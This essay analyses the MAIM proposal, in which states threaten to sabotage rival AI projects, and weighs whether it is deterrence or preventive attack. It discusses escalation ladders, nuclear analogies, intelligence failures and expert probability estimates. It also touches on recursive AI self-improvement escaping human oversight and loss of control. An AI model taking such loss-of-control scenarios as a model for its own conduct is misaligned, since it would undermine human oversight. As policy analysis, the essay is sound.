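# Threats against rival AI projects: deterrence or a doctrine of preventive attack?

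## The proposals and the terms used to classify them

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime in which states expect their rivals to disable any AI project that seeks dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Their strategy also covers keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. Only the part on deterrence concerns threats against other powerful states.

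Proponents compare the regime with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Critics reply that a state that disables a rival's research before the rival has attacked anyone is waging preventive war, whatever it calls the policy. The label matters because governments have long treated deterrent threats as a normal part of relations between states, while few international lawyers defend preventive strikes. The target also has to work out which it faces, since restraint protects it from a deterrent threat but may not protect it from a preventive attack.

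### Two dangers and one trigger

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built it alone would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system.

Suppose first that a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it. The authors regard superintelligence more as a way to speed up all later military research than as a weapon, so its owner could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, for instance by locating every hidden submarine or building an impenetrable missile defence. It could then decide whether its rivals survived. Promises of good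 conduct would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

If the state loses control, the AI system threatens everyone, including that state's allies. A rival can therefore conclude that it is in danger without working out whether the state is more likely to keep control or lose it.

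This dilemma leaves out a milder possibility. A state might build very capable AI, keep control of it, and gain an advantage that its rivals find damaging but tolerable, as they have found most military advantages. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, question whether either side could pull decisively ahead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. MAIM's proponents answer by pointing to what they call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of AI-led research that does a decade's work in a year or even a month. At that pace, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. The process would also have minimal human oversight, which makes it a likely route to losing control.

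Recursion is the most definite trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja name. They distinguish it from present-day research in which AI assists people, and they write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on its own. They reject artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, as a threshold because they consider it too vacuous to shape anyone's expectations.

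### The five rungs

The threatened response is a ladder of measures, each graver than the one below it:

1. Espionage: states spy on rival AI projects to learn how far they have got.
2. Covert sabotage: a state secretly interferes with a project.
3. Overt cyberattack: a state disrupts the project's computing openly, and accepts that the target will recognise an attack.
4. Strikes on data centres: a state destroys the project's buildings and machines with missiles or other physical ("kinetic") force.
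5. Wider hostilities: a state threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI, or moves up the military escalation ladders that already exist between the two countries.

The paper uses "maiming attack" to mean any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missile strikes. The term excludes espionage, which damages nothing, but every more severe measure depends on espionage because a state has to know what a rival is doing before it can object.

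Hendrycks and colleagues write about the fourth rung with some distance, saying that "some leaders may contemplate" such strikes but that they are probably unnecessary because lesser measures would suffice. That judgment depends on the lesser measures continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers MAIM as an alternative to an AI race, raises the possibility that frontier projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. This would leave only the threat of ballistic attack, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

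The ladder also lets a state signal rising discomfort and a readiness to go further. Starting low and pausing between steps gives the rival several chances to change course. The paper recommends that states describe their ladders to each other in advance, place data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should leave their projects somewhat exposed, because a rival could see very heavy protection as a drastic escalation.

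Less of the MAIM argument is advice than it may appear. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between AI powers, because their AI projects are valuable, frightening and easy to disrupt. Their recommendations concern how to keep that situation from going wrong. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accordingly treats the core of the argument as a forecast that countries "will forcibly prevent" rivals from racing to superintelligence. A forecast that states will attack differs from a doctrine that they should, but a government that publicly based its policy on the forecast would turn it into something close to a doctrine.

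*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, "Threat of Sabotage", and treats MAIM as one version of it. The paper says this regime may come about by default, and classifies it as deterrence because the consequences of breaking the norms are "hopefully large enough to prevent deviation". The term covers two very different situations. The threat alone could be enough, with countries policing themselves, or there could be repeated sabotage of increasing severity. The paper expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely the regime is and how stable it would be. In a 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, set out a comparable range of options for countering a Chinese lead in AGI, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

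### Mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each knows that the other could still destroy it afterwards. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, compared the two superpowers to "two scorpions in a bottle". Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* revives the image for the AI race. Large arsenals alone do not produce MAD, because a side that could destroy the other's weapons on the ground would have a reason to attack in a crisis, and the other side, knowing this, would have a reason to fire its weapons before it lost them. A secure second strike removes both reasons, because enough forces would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Missile submarines supplied such forces, since neither navy could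 expect to find and sink all of the other's boats at once. In 1972 Washington and Moscow also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept each vulnerable to the other's retaliation by limiting their defences against missiles.

Some of this carries over to MAIM. The advice against heavily protecting AI projects resembles the logic of the 1972 treaty, and the fear of a strategic monopoly corresponds to the nuclear fear that a rival will eliminate everyone else's ability to launch a second strike.

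Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and cannot undo it, so it is useful only if the attacker expects it beforehand. A maiming attack comes before the rival has used its AI against anyone, and it sets the project back even if the rival never expected it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* states that the threat of retaliatory strikes is not the core mechanism of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, calling the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and writing that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". They also think the target doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, since the general risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no culprit is identified.

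### Deterrence, compellence, preemption and prevention

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them expect that it will bring them more harm than benefit or that it will fail. Each expectation corresponds to a different kind of threat.

Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return for an unwanted act. The standard example is the American promise to answer a Soviet nuclear attack by devastating the Soviet Union. Deterrence by denial means making the act look likely to fail. For example, the Nixon administration proposed in 1969 to defend American missile silos with interceptors, hoping to convince Soviet planners that a first strike would not disarm the United States.

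Compellence, a term the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using threats or force to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing, as when President Kennedy demanded in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already shipped to Cuba. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to reverse itself in public, whereas a deterred state can pretend it never meant to act. The distinction matters for AI because the projects that worry a rival may be well advanced by the time anyone issues a threat.

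Preemption and prevention both involve using force rather than only threatening it. Preemption means striking first because a state believes an enemy's attack is under way or about to begin. Robert Sprague, who reviewed American defences for the government in 1957, recalled General Curtis LeMay saying he would hit Soviet bombers on their airfields if he saw them massing for an attack. Prevention means striking first to stop a danger that may arise later, usually because the balance of power is shifting. American officials in the early 1960s considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China had tested a bomb, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite that episode as evidence that fear of a rising rival can lead governments to consider such attacks.

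### One proposal, several labels

Hendrycks and his co-authors have applied nearly all of these terms to one proposal, MAIM. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it "a deterrence regime" that works through "preventive sabotage by rivals". In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAD is built around retaliation, whereas MAIM "represents AI preemption", and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

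Their phrasing has varied elsewhere too. The executive summary circulated at the launch in March 2025 said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the text dated 14 April, the corresponding sentence says that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence", although the abstract still contains "preventive sabotage". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the authors wrote that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes rivals who would "threaten or employ preventive sabotage", and the center's advocacy arm used the phrase "the threat of preventive sabotage".

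Descriptions of MAIM differ mainly in whether they apply the term to the sabotage or to the threat of it. The labels "deterrence" and "preventive attack" might both be right, since the threat deters and the sabotage, if the threat fails, is preventive. Under MAD, the act that follows a failed threat is retaliation against a state that has already attacked.

"Preventive" and "preemptive" are harder to reconcile, because on the usual definitions they imply opposite things about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an "imminent threat", which preemption requires. Yet they also treat "outright preventive war" as something separate and worse, which a country such as Russia might choose if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's models. They say MAIM should make such a war less likely. Disruption and preventive war seem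 to differ in that passage more in scale than in timing. They defend the overall label of deterrence by saying that it covers any shaping of a rival's perception of risk, a definition broad enough to include many kinds of action.

### Four questions

Four questions make the labels easier to assess: who uses force first, what triggers it, how near the harm is, and whether the target can avoid attack. The usual answers follow.

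| Term | Who uses force first | What triggers the response | How near the harm is | Can the target avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by punishment | The deterred state, if it defies the threat | The forbidden act | It has happened | Yes, by not acting |
| Deterrence by denial | Usually the deterred state | An attempt at the forbidden act | It is under way | Yes, by not trying |
| Compellence | Often the state making the demand | Refusal to stop or undo something | It varies | Yes, by complying |
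| Preemption | The state that feels threatened | Signs of an attack | Close | Only by standing down at once |
| Prevention | The state that feels threatened | A rival's growing power | Distant, and uncertain | Seldom, short of giving up the growth |

MAIM does not fit neatly into any row. In the ordinary sense of "force", the state that fears the project uses force first. Hendrycks and Khoja dispute this description, arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a response.

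The trigger is less settled than the emphasis on recursion suggests. Inspectors or spies might in principle confirm that a project is using recursion, but the "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" in the abstract is an intention. Two governments can look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it shows such a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that states disrupt projects whenever they perceive them as imminent threats, which makes the trigger depend on the attacker's perception.

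The law of self-defence has traditionally required a threatened attack to be imminent before force is justified. Months or years might pass between the start of a recursion and a finished superintelligence, and its owner would then still have to decide to use it against someone, although a loss of control would not require that decision.

A target's ability to avoid attack depends on assurance, the promise implied in any deterrent threat that the threatening state will not attack if the target complies. A government told to forgo only fully autonomous AI research knows what it must give up and can hope for safety in return. If the real demand is that it never gain a large lead in AI by any method, it can comply only by staying behind.

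## The case that the threats are deterrence

Defenders of MAIM argue that a government that expected a rival to build superintelligence alone would want to stop it, even if nobody had written a doctrine saying so. Hendrycks and Khoja, who set out this defence at length in September 2025, add that governments already have the people to do it. Intelligence services routinely spy on foreign technology, and military cyber commands prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake.

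States also have the means to carry out these threats. Building a leading AI system takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would be slow and would set back its research, so the best-protected project might fall behind.

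On this view, much of the criticism of MAIM applies to any race for superintelligence. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and his co-authors warn that a state might attack too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warns that states cannot easily observe one another's AI work and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but reply that they come with advanced AI, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

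That is a fair reply, but it involves an important concession to the critics. Hendrycks and Khoja call the default they want to improve on "unstructured preemption", so they agree that the underlying impulse is to strike first. Some of Schmidt's own remarks express only that impulse. In a keynote reported by Fortune (2025), he imagined a competitor about six months behind the United States and said the lagging side would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centres to avoid permanent domination. This describes what a frightened government might do, whereas a deterrent threat is a warning the government would give beforehand in the hope of never having to attack.

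### From impulse to conditional threat

MAIM's defenders argue that the threat of sabotage is deterrence because it is conditional. Hendrycks speaks of "a conditional threat of sabotage" in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). If a state stays away from an intelligence recursion, its rivals leave its data centres alone. The Center for AI Safety therefore holds that the threat of intervention could be enough on its own.

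For the threat to deter, the target has to know which activity will trigger sabotage, believe that its rival can and will act, and trust that stopping will end the danger. Talks about thresholds identify the forbidden activity. Graduated responses make the threat easier to believe, because a government that would hesitate to fire missiles at a nuclear power might well disrupt its computing. Inspection lets the target prove that it has stopped.

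Suppose an American company hands more and more of its research to AI systems, and Chinese intelligence notices. If the two governments have no prior understanding, Beijing may see this as a bid for dominance and attack with everything it has, and Washington may see the attack as the start of a war. If they have already discussed thresholds and responses, Beijing can begin with a small disruption. Washington can then recognise the disruption as an objection to a particular kind of research, and inspectors can check whether that research has ended.

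Hendrycks and Khoja say the most basic version of this deterrence needs no new treaty. Sturdier versions need verification, such as checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They expect the threat to lead to such measures, since states will not rush to open their data centres without a strong reason, and wary states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt they cannot enforce. They intend the standoff to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. Hendrycks also leaves room for superintelligence later, under terms rivals could accept, such as clearly sharing the benefits. In the meantime the powers could compete in robotics, chips and drones.

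Most of the stability in this picture comes from arrangements that governments would still have to make. A critic could agree that the finished regime would be deterrence but argue that sabotaging a rival with no agreed threshold and no inspectors would not be. One of Hendrycks's precedents also fits less well than it seems to, because it relies partly on deterrence by retaliation, which MAIM is supposed to do without. He says that China could take down the American power grid but does not, partly because it expects that the United States "would probably do the same back".

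### The 1972 treaty and the advice against fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against heavily protecting AI projects, which is the most counterintuitive part of the case, and they support this advice by comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two defended sites each, with up to a hundred interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A country with a good missile defence might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its damaged enemy could still fire. Foreseeing this, its enemy would build more missiles. By staying exposed, each side gave the other some evidence that it did not plan to strike first.

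Once an AI project is out of reach of sabotage, its owner can ignore the threat, and rivals who see the project being secured may sabotage it while they still can. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks applies this reasoning to the secrecy of AI companies. He says security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years, and companies would lose much of their workforce because many of their leading researchers are Chinese nationals. He thinks it would also make the standoff less stable. He cites the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, as a case of states giving up some secrecy for stability.

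The advice to build data centres far from cities also has a precedent in nuclear strategy. Planners came to prefer military bases over cities as targets, a policy known as city avoidance. Hendrycks wants data centres to be remote and have their own power supply, so that a rival could disable one without cutting off civilians' power. He thinks missile strikes are unnecessary if states prepare milder methods.

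But the treaty kept cities exposed and left both governments free to protect their retaliatory forces. It even allowed one of the two defended sites to be a field of missile silos. If an AI project resembles a weapon, the nuclear precedent seems to favour protecting it.

Defenders of MAIM could answer that a rival's AI project resembles a missile defence because it would end mutual vulnerability. This is probably the better reading when the project is a bid for dominance, but it works less well for an ordinary data centre that also serves businesses and armed forces. Limits on missile defences were easier to check, because governments could count interceptors and large radars by satellite and neither had much civilian use.

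*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an American policy agenda for the security of AI systems, instead recommends a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI. Washington would commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. A minor Chinese disruption of an American project, which could be a useful warning under MAIM, would call for punishment under this kind of strategy, and both governments would describe their actions as deterrence.

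### Why neither retaliation nor a culprit is necessary

Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, lacks reliable retaliation and confidence about who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard because MAIM is a different kind of deterrence.

A formal comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to AGI, helps to show what is at issue. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. The attacker breaks even when

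V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented figures of 1 for I and 100 for D, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12. At 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Retaliation therefore deters very strongly once success becomes unlikely. The study finds no comparable deterrent in a race to AGI, because a winner who keeps control dominates the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate, and a winner losing control would ruin them both.

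Hendrycks and Khoja would not dispute this, since it is why MAIM's threat has to take effect before anyone wins. The formula also shows what MAIM gives up by not threatening retaliation. If sabotage is the only penalty, a state whose project fails loses only what it spent, so D drops out and the break-even prize is I divided by π. With the same figures and a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize needs to be worth only 10. Sabotage can still discourage a bid by making success unlikely, but a state that values superintelligence highly enough will try anyway. Rehman and his co-authors make the related argument that a state loses about as much by stopping as by suffering the attack.

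A government has to know who attacked it in order to retaliate, but it can be deterred from starting a recursion just by expecting that someone will sabotage it.

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to the critics' description of the policy when they write that rivals would act "not in response to an attack". Anonymous sabotage is also hard to reconcile with an escalation ladder, since a company that suffers an unexplained failure may blame its own engineers and start again. A state could announce its ladder in general terms and stay silent about each incident. The target would then know that somebody objected, but not which state to ask for a promise to stop the sabotage.

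### Ambiguous red lines

Several critics say that MAIM cannot work without a clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja offer recursion as one, but they mainly argue that deterrence does not require precision. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" without a complete definition, and people still adjust their conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which does try to be exact, particularly fragile.

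Delaney gives a similar example in the IAPS essay. NATO has no published rule for what a Russian aircraft must do before an alliance member shoots it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire. He also writes that ambiguous threats have to work against a state that approaches a recursion through small increases in computing power and automation, none of which looks like the moment to intervene.

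David Abecassis, a critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier threshold with a wider margin of safety.

Hendrycks and Khoja's examples support ambiguity about how much of a known act is too much. Everyone understands that destroying a power grid is hostile, and a government gives up little by refraining from it. But AI research gradually becomes the forbidden activity, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to continue it. The legal analogy also depends on judges, who decide what was reasonable and whose rulings guide later cases. Between states, the threatening government would interpret its own standard. Hendrycks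 and Khoja hope that continuing talks will narrow the uncertainty. They add that in the worst case the target would learn from an early escalation that it had crossed a line, which would mean learning the rule by being attacked.

### If the rival races on

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM would be worthwhile even against a state that pursues superintelligence at all costs. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, could steer the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody ever attacked it, which would leave less for research. If it fortified its project while refusing inspections and negotiations, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of belligerent intent and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", which the essay does not specify.

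Only steering a state towards safer methods is clearly deterrence, because it offers the state a way to continue AI research unharmed. Forcing a rival to pay for protection slows it down whether or not it changes its mind. Treating that protection as proof of hostility is riskier still, since a state that only feared sabotage would also protect itself. The fallback argument shows that a policy of threats could achieve something after deterrence had failed, and critics who call MAIM a plan for preventive attack are mostly worried about that stage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that matters would go so far, because they do not believe that a state expecting such a robust response would race regardless of the consequences.

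### How likely the dynamic is

Delaney tries to put numbers on the argument. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens, though he notes that the roles could be reversed or Russia could take China's place. He breaks the forecast into three claims and gives his confidence in each:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent). He means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.
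2. If so, China will carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 per cent).

Delaney puts the chance that the dynamic slows AI development by six months or more at about 25 per cent, the product of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6.

He doubts the first claim partly because many influential Chinese figures are sceptical of superintelligence, and because even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon. China might also hold back from attacking because it feared escalation or was confident it could catch up by copying. The American public would presumably rather avoid nuclear war than win the race, but hawks could portray backing down as weakness, and Washington might dismiss Chinese warnings as a bluff.

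Readers who commented on the Substack version of the IAPS essay disagreed with him in both directions. One put the chance of a regime of low-level sabotage at about 60 per cent, but the chance that China would go as far as direct strikes at only 20 per cent. Another doubted that elderly party leaders would be sure enough of such an outlandish danger to risk starting a war over it. These are all personal judgments, and their spread is more informative than any single figure.

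The 25 per cent also leaves out the case in which the threat works without an attack. Delaney counts the second claim as true only if attacks actually delay American AI by six months, so the claim would be false if the threat were so convincing that Washington never raced and Beijing never attacked. He puts the chance of such a delay at 42 per cent, and the 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. He mentions that the United States might decline to race if it expected this outcome, but he doesn't include that possibility in his multiplication. His figure therefore measures sabotage followed by submission, which is closer to compellence than to deterrence.

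### From forecast to policy

Delaney separates two conclusions that he thinks earlier responses had confused. "Descriptive MAIM" is the prediction that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Someone could believe this prediction and still dread the outcome. "Normative MAIM" is the recommendation that people help bring about a world in which the two countries advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage.

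Delaney thinks the choice between MAIM and a US race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how far extra time would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. He advises people who prefer MAIM to favour remote data centres and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. People who would rather see the United States race should, he says, fortify the data centres and have Washington commit itself to severe retaliation.

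To deter American developers, China would have to say what they must avoid, show that it could act, and persuade them that it would leave a compliant project alone. A prediction of sabotage is not a deterrence policy, because it sets no condition and offers no assurance. China might secretly sabotage a project as predicted, but developers who did not expect it would have had no reason to hold back, and those who did might have hidden their work instead.

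By the defenders' own account, little of this existed when they made their proposal. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he did not think such ideas were on China's radar, and that he was describing where the world might be later. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to make China more worried about a race to superintelligence. Both remarks are in tension with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM already describes relations between AI powers. They can reply that the claim concerns incentives and vulnerabilities, which may exist before governments notice them, but a threat cannot deter a government that does not know about it.

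## The case that they amount to preventive attack

A government that knows about the threat may see it as a plan to attack first. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, raised this objection in March 2025, the same month that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM. The commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", a phrase that Hendrycks and Khoja later quoted and disputed. Mazarr returned to the subject in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he contrasted his approach with "threats of preventive war".

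Critics often conflate the charge that MAIM is preventive with the charge that it would not work, but either could be true without the other. A state that ruined a rival's most advanced project overnight would have carried out a successful preventive attack, while a state that threatened ordinary retaliation would be practising deterrence even if the threat failed. Poor intelligence and well-protected data centres are therefore reasons to think that MAIM would not work. They support the charge of prevention only indirectly, because a state whose threat fails to deter must either back down or attack.

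### Force first, against a capability

Suppose Chinese officials conclude that an American company is close to an intelligence recursion, and a Chinese cyber unit wrecks the company's work. China has attacked before any American forces have moved, in response to what the United States might be able to do in a year or two and might then decide to do. This is the core of the charge that MAIM is preventive, and it would hold even if China's intelligence were perfect and the operation went as planned.

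Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments currently regard training AI systems as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Under MAIM, governments would have to treat a large enough training run as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney offer this as a reason to doubt that governments will behave as MAIM predicts, but it also suggests that most of the world would blame the state that struck first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

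The charge of preventive attack is weaker for the less escalatory steps, such as cyberattacks. IAPS observes that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, while strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. Disrupting a training run with a cyberattack is preventive in the sense that it stops a future danger, but "preventive war" is a misleading name for it.

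What the saboteur does with its own AI programme also matters. IAPS expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. China would then be using force to improve its position in the balance of power, which is the usual motive for preventive attack. If China accepted the same limits it imposed on the United States, its sabotage would look more like enforcing a common rule, though the United States might never have agreed to that rule.

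MAIM's proponents hope that the threat will make sabotage unnecessary. Critics who argue that the policy amounts to preventive attack in practice have to show that the threat would often fail and that governments would then carry it out.

### First strikes and mutual destruction

Mazarr claims that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He says nuclear peace depended on the inability of either side to launch a first strike. Either side could have launched one, but his point is that neither could have done so and escaped devastating retaliation. He concedes that both superpowers toyed with weapons and plans for striking first, but he thinks their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile.

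Nuclear deterrence relies on each side expecting that a first strike would not prevent retaliation. If MAIM kept the peace, it would be because each government expected a first strike on its AI projects to succeed, and so held back from racing. Each would therefore have to stay ready to strike first and leave its own projects open to attack.

An American president in the 1970s who received an ambiguous warning of Soviet missiles could wait, because submarines could still retaliate after the missiles landed. A president who received an ambiguous report of recursive self-improvement at a Chinese AI project might lose the chance to intervene by waiting, since a finished superintelligence could presumably protect the project that produced it. Rehman and his co-authors describe this as a kind of veto, because whichever state reaches superintelligence before the other strikes can then prevent the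 strike. Both states would have a reason to hurry their own research and to attack early. The RAND authors expected each to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja treat the comparison with mutual destruction as a teaching device, so Mazarr's inversion does not refute their argument. It does mean that they cannot cite the long nuclear peace as evidence that MAIM would be stable. But a mistaken cyberattack on a training run might waste money and months of work, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could have killed millions of people. A state's readiness to attack quickly is less frightening when it would use only the less severe forms of attack, provided that the target does not escalate.

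### What an attacker would have to know

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made mutual assured destruction work. A nuclear attack was an unmistakable line to cross, the victim could see it coming and would know who had launched it, and enough of the victim's forces would survive to retaliate. Retaliation would almost certainly succeed, the weapons would not launch themselves, and both sides understood all of this. They judge that MAIM lacks the clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and may lack the other three.

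Because there is no red line, a racing state can advance in small steps, a tactic called salami slicing. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore lists as one condition for deterrence that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.

Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers argues that a government might not be able to see a rival's progress even if it knew what to look for. Chips, computing power and data centres are easiest to count, but they may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellite images would show little of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to build than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

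Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. The work is also spread across many sites. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories at the frontier, and he thinks Chinese ones are much harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted verification will help once development becomes less centralised, but Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. More spying could make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the rival's work too. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong incentive to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

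A government could therefore sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and orders sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the other, American agencies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service detects nine out of ten genuine recursions and raises a false alarm in one out of every ten years in which nothing dangerous is happening. If the chance that a rival is on the verge in a given year is 2 per cent, only about 16 per cent of the alarms will be genuine. If the chance is 30 per cent, about 79 per cent will be. The alarms would therefore be a poor basis for an attack early in a race, when the chance is low, and a fairly good one later. Yet fear of waiting too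 long pushes governments to attack early, when the alarms are least reliable.

Arnold also describes a "preemptive spiral", related to political scientists' spiral model, in which each state's precautions alarm the other. If a government merely suspects that its rival sees it as close to superintelligence, it might strike first to avoid being struck. Even so, his conclusion is milder than RAND's. He calls MAIM a necessary starting point and thinks it could work if states tracked more indicators and set clear thresholds. He objects to MAIM because he thinks it would not work as it stands, not because it is preventive.

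### Whether the attacks would succeed

Rehman and his co-authors doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr summarises their view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites.

The figure of "hundreds" holds only if a rival can easily shift its work among many sites. If a recursion needs a few of the very largest data centres, an attacker has far fewer targets, and IAPS notes that computing is currently very centralised. But if projects became as resistant to cyberattack as *Against racing to AGI* warns they might, their rivals would have to rely on the missile strikes that RAND considers infeasible.

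The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as a warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning to show that vague threats can deter. If they are right, the warning should also deter China from sabotaging American AI.

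Sabotage is also dangerous because the victim may not know who did it. Wildeford and Delaney imagine AI systems that imitate another country's methods, or an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. Even if anonymous sabotage can deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja maintain, the victim may still guess at the culprit. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If Washington blamed Beijing for a Russian operation, it might retaliate against the wrong country.

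These doubts are hard to reconcile with the charge of preventive war. If attacks on AI projects could not succeed, and fear of retaliation stopped anyone from trying, MAIM would be a bluff and nobody would carry out a preventive attack. The RAND researchers argue both that the threat is not credible and that it would leave the world in a state where a small provocation could start a conflict. Both can be true only if frightened governments would attempt attacks that were unlikely to work. That is quite possible, especially with cyberattacks, which are inexpensive to attempt. But predicting such attacks is different from predicting that everybody will ignore the threat, and critics rarely say which they expect.

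### How much of the danger comes from the race itself

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute most of these dangers to the race itself and claim that without cooperative measures, escalation between rational states is "unavoidable".

Their reply works well for one of Arnold's two mistakes. If American agencies miss a Chinese breakthrough, the United States is in trouble whatever its policy on sabotage. But a false alarm does most of its damage when a government has prepared to attack in response. A government with no such plans might instead spend more on its own research or ask Beijing what is going on.

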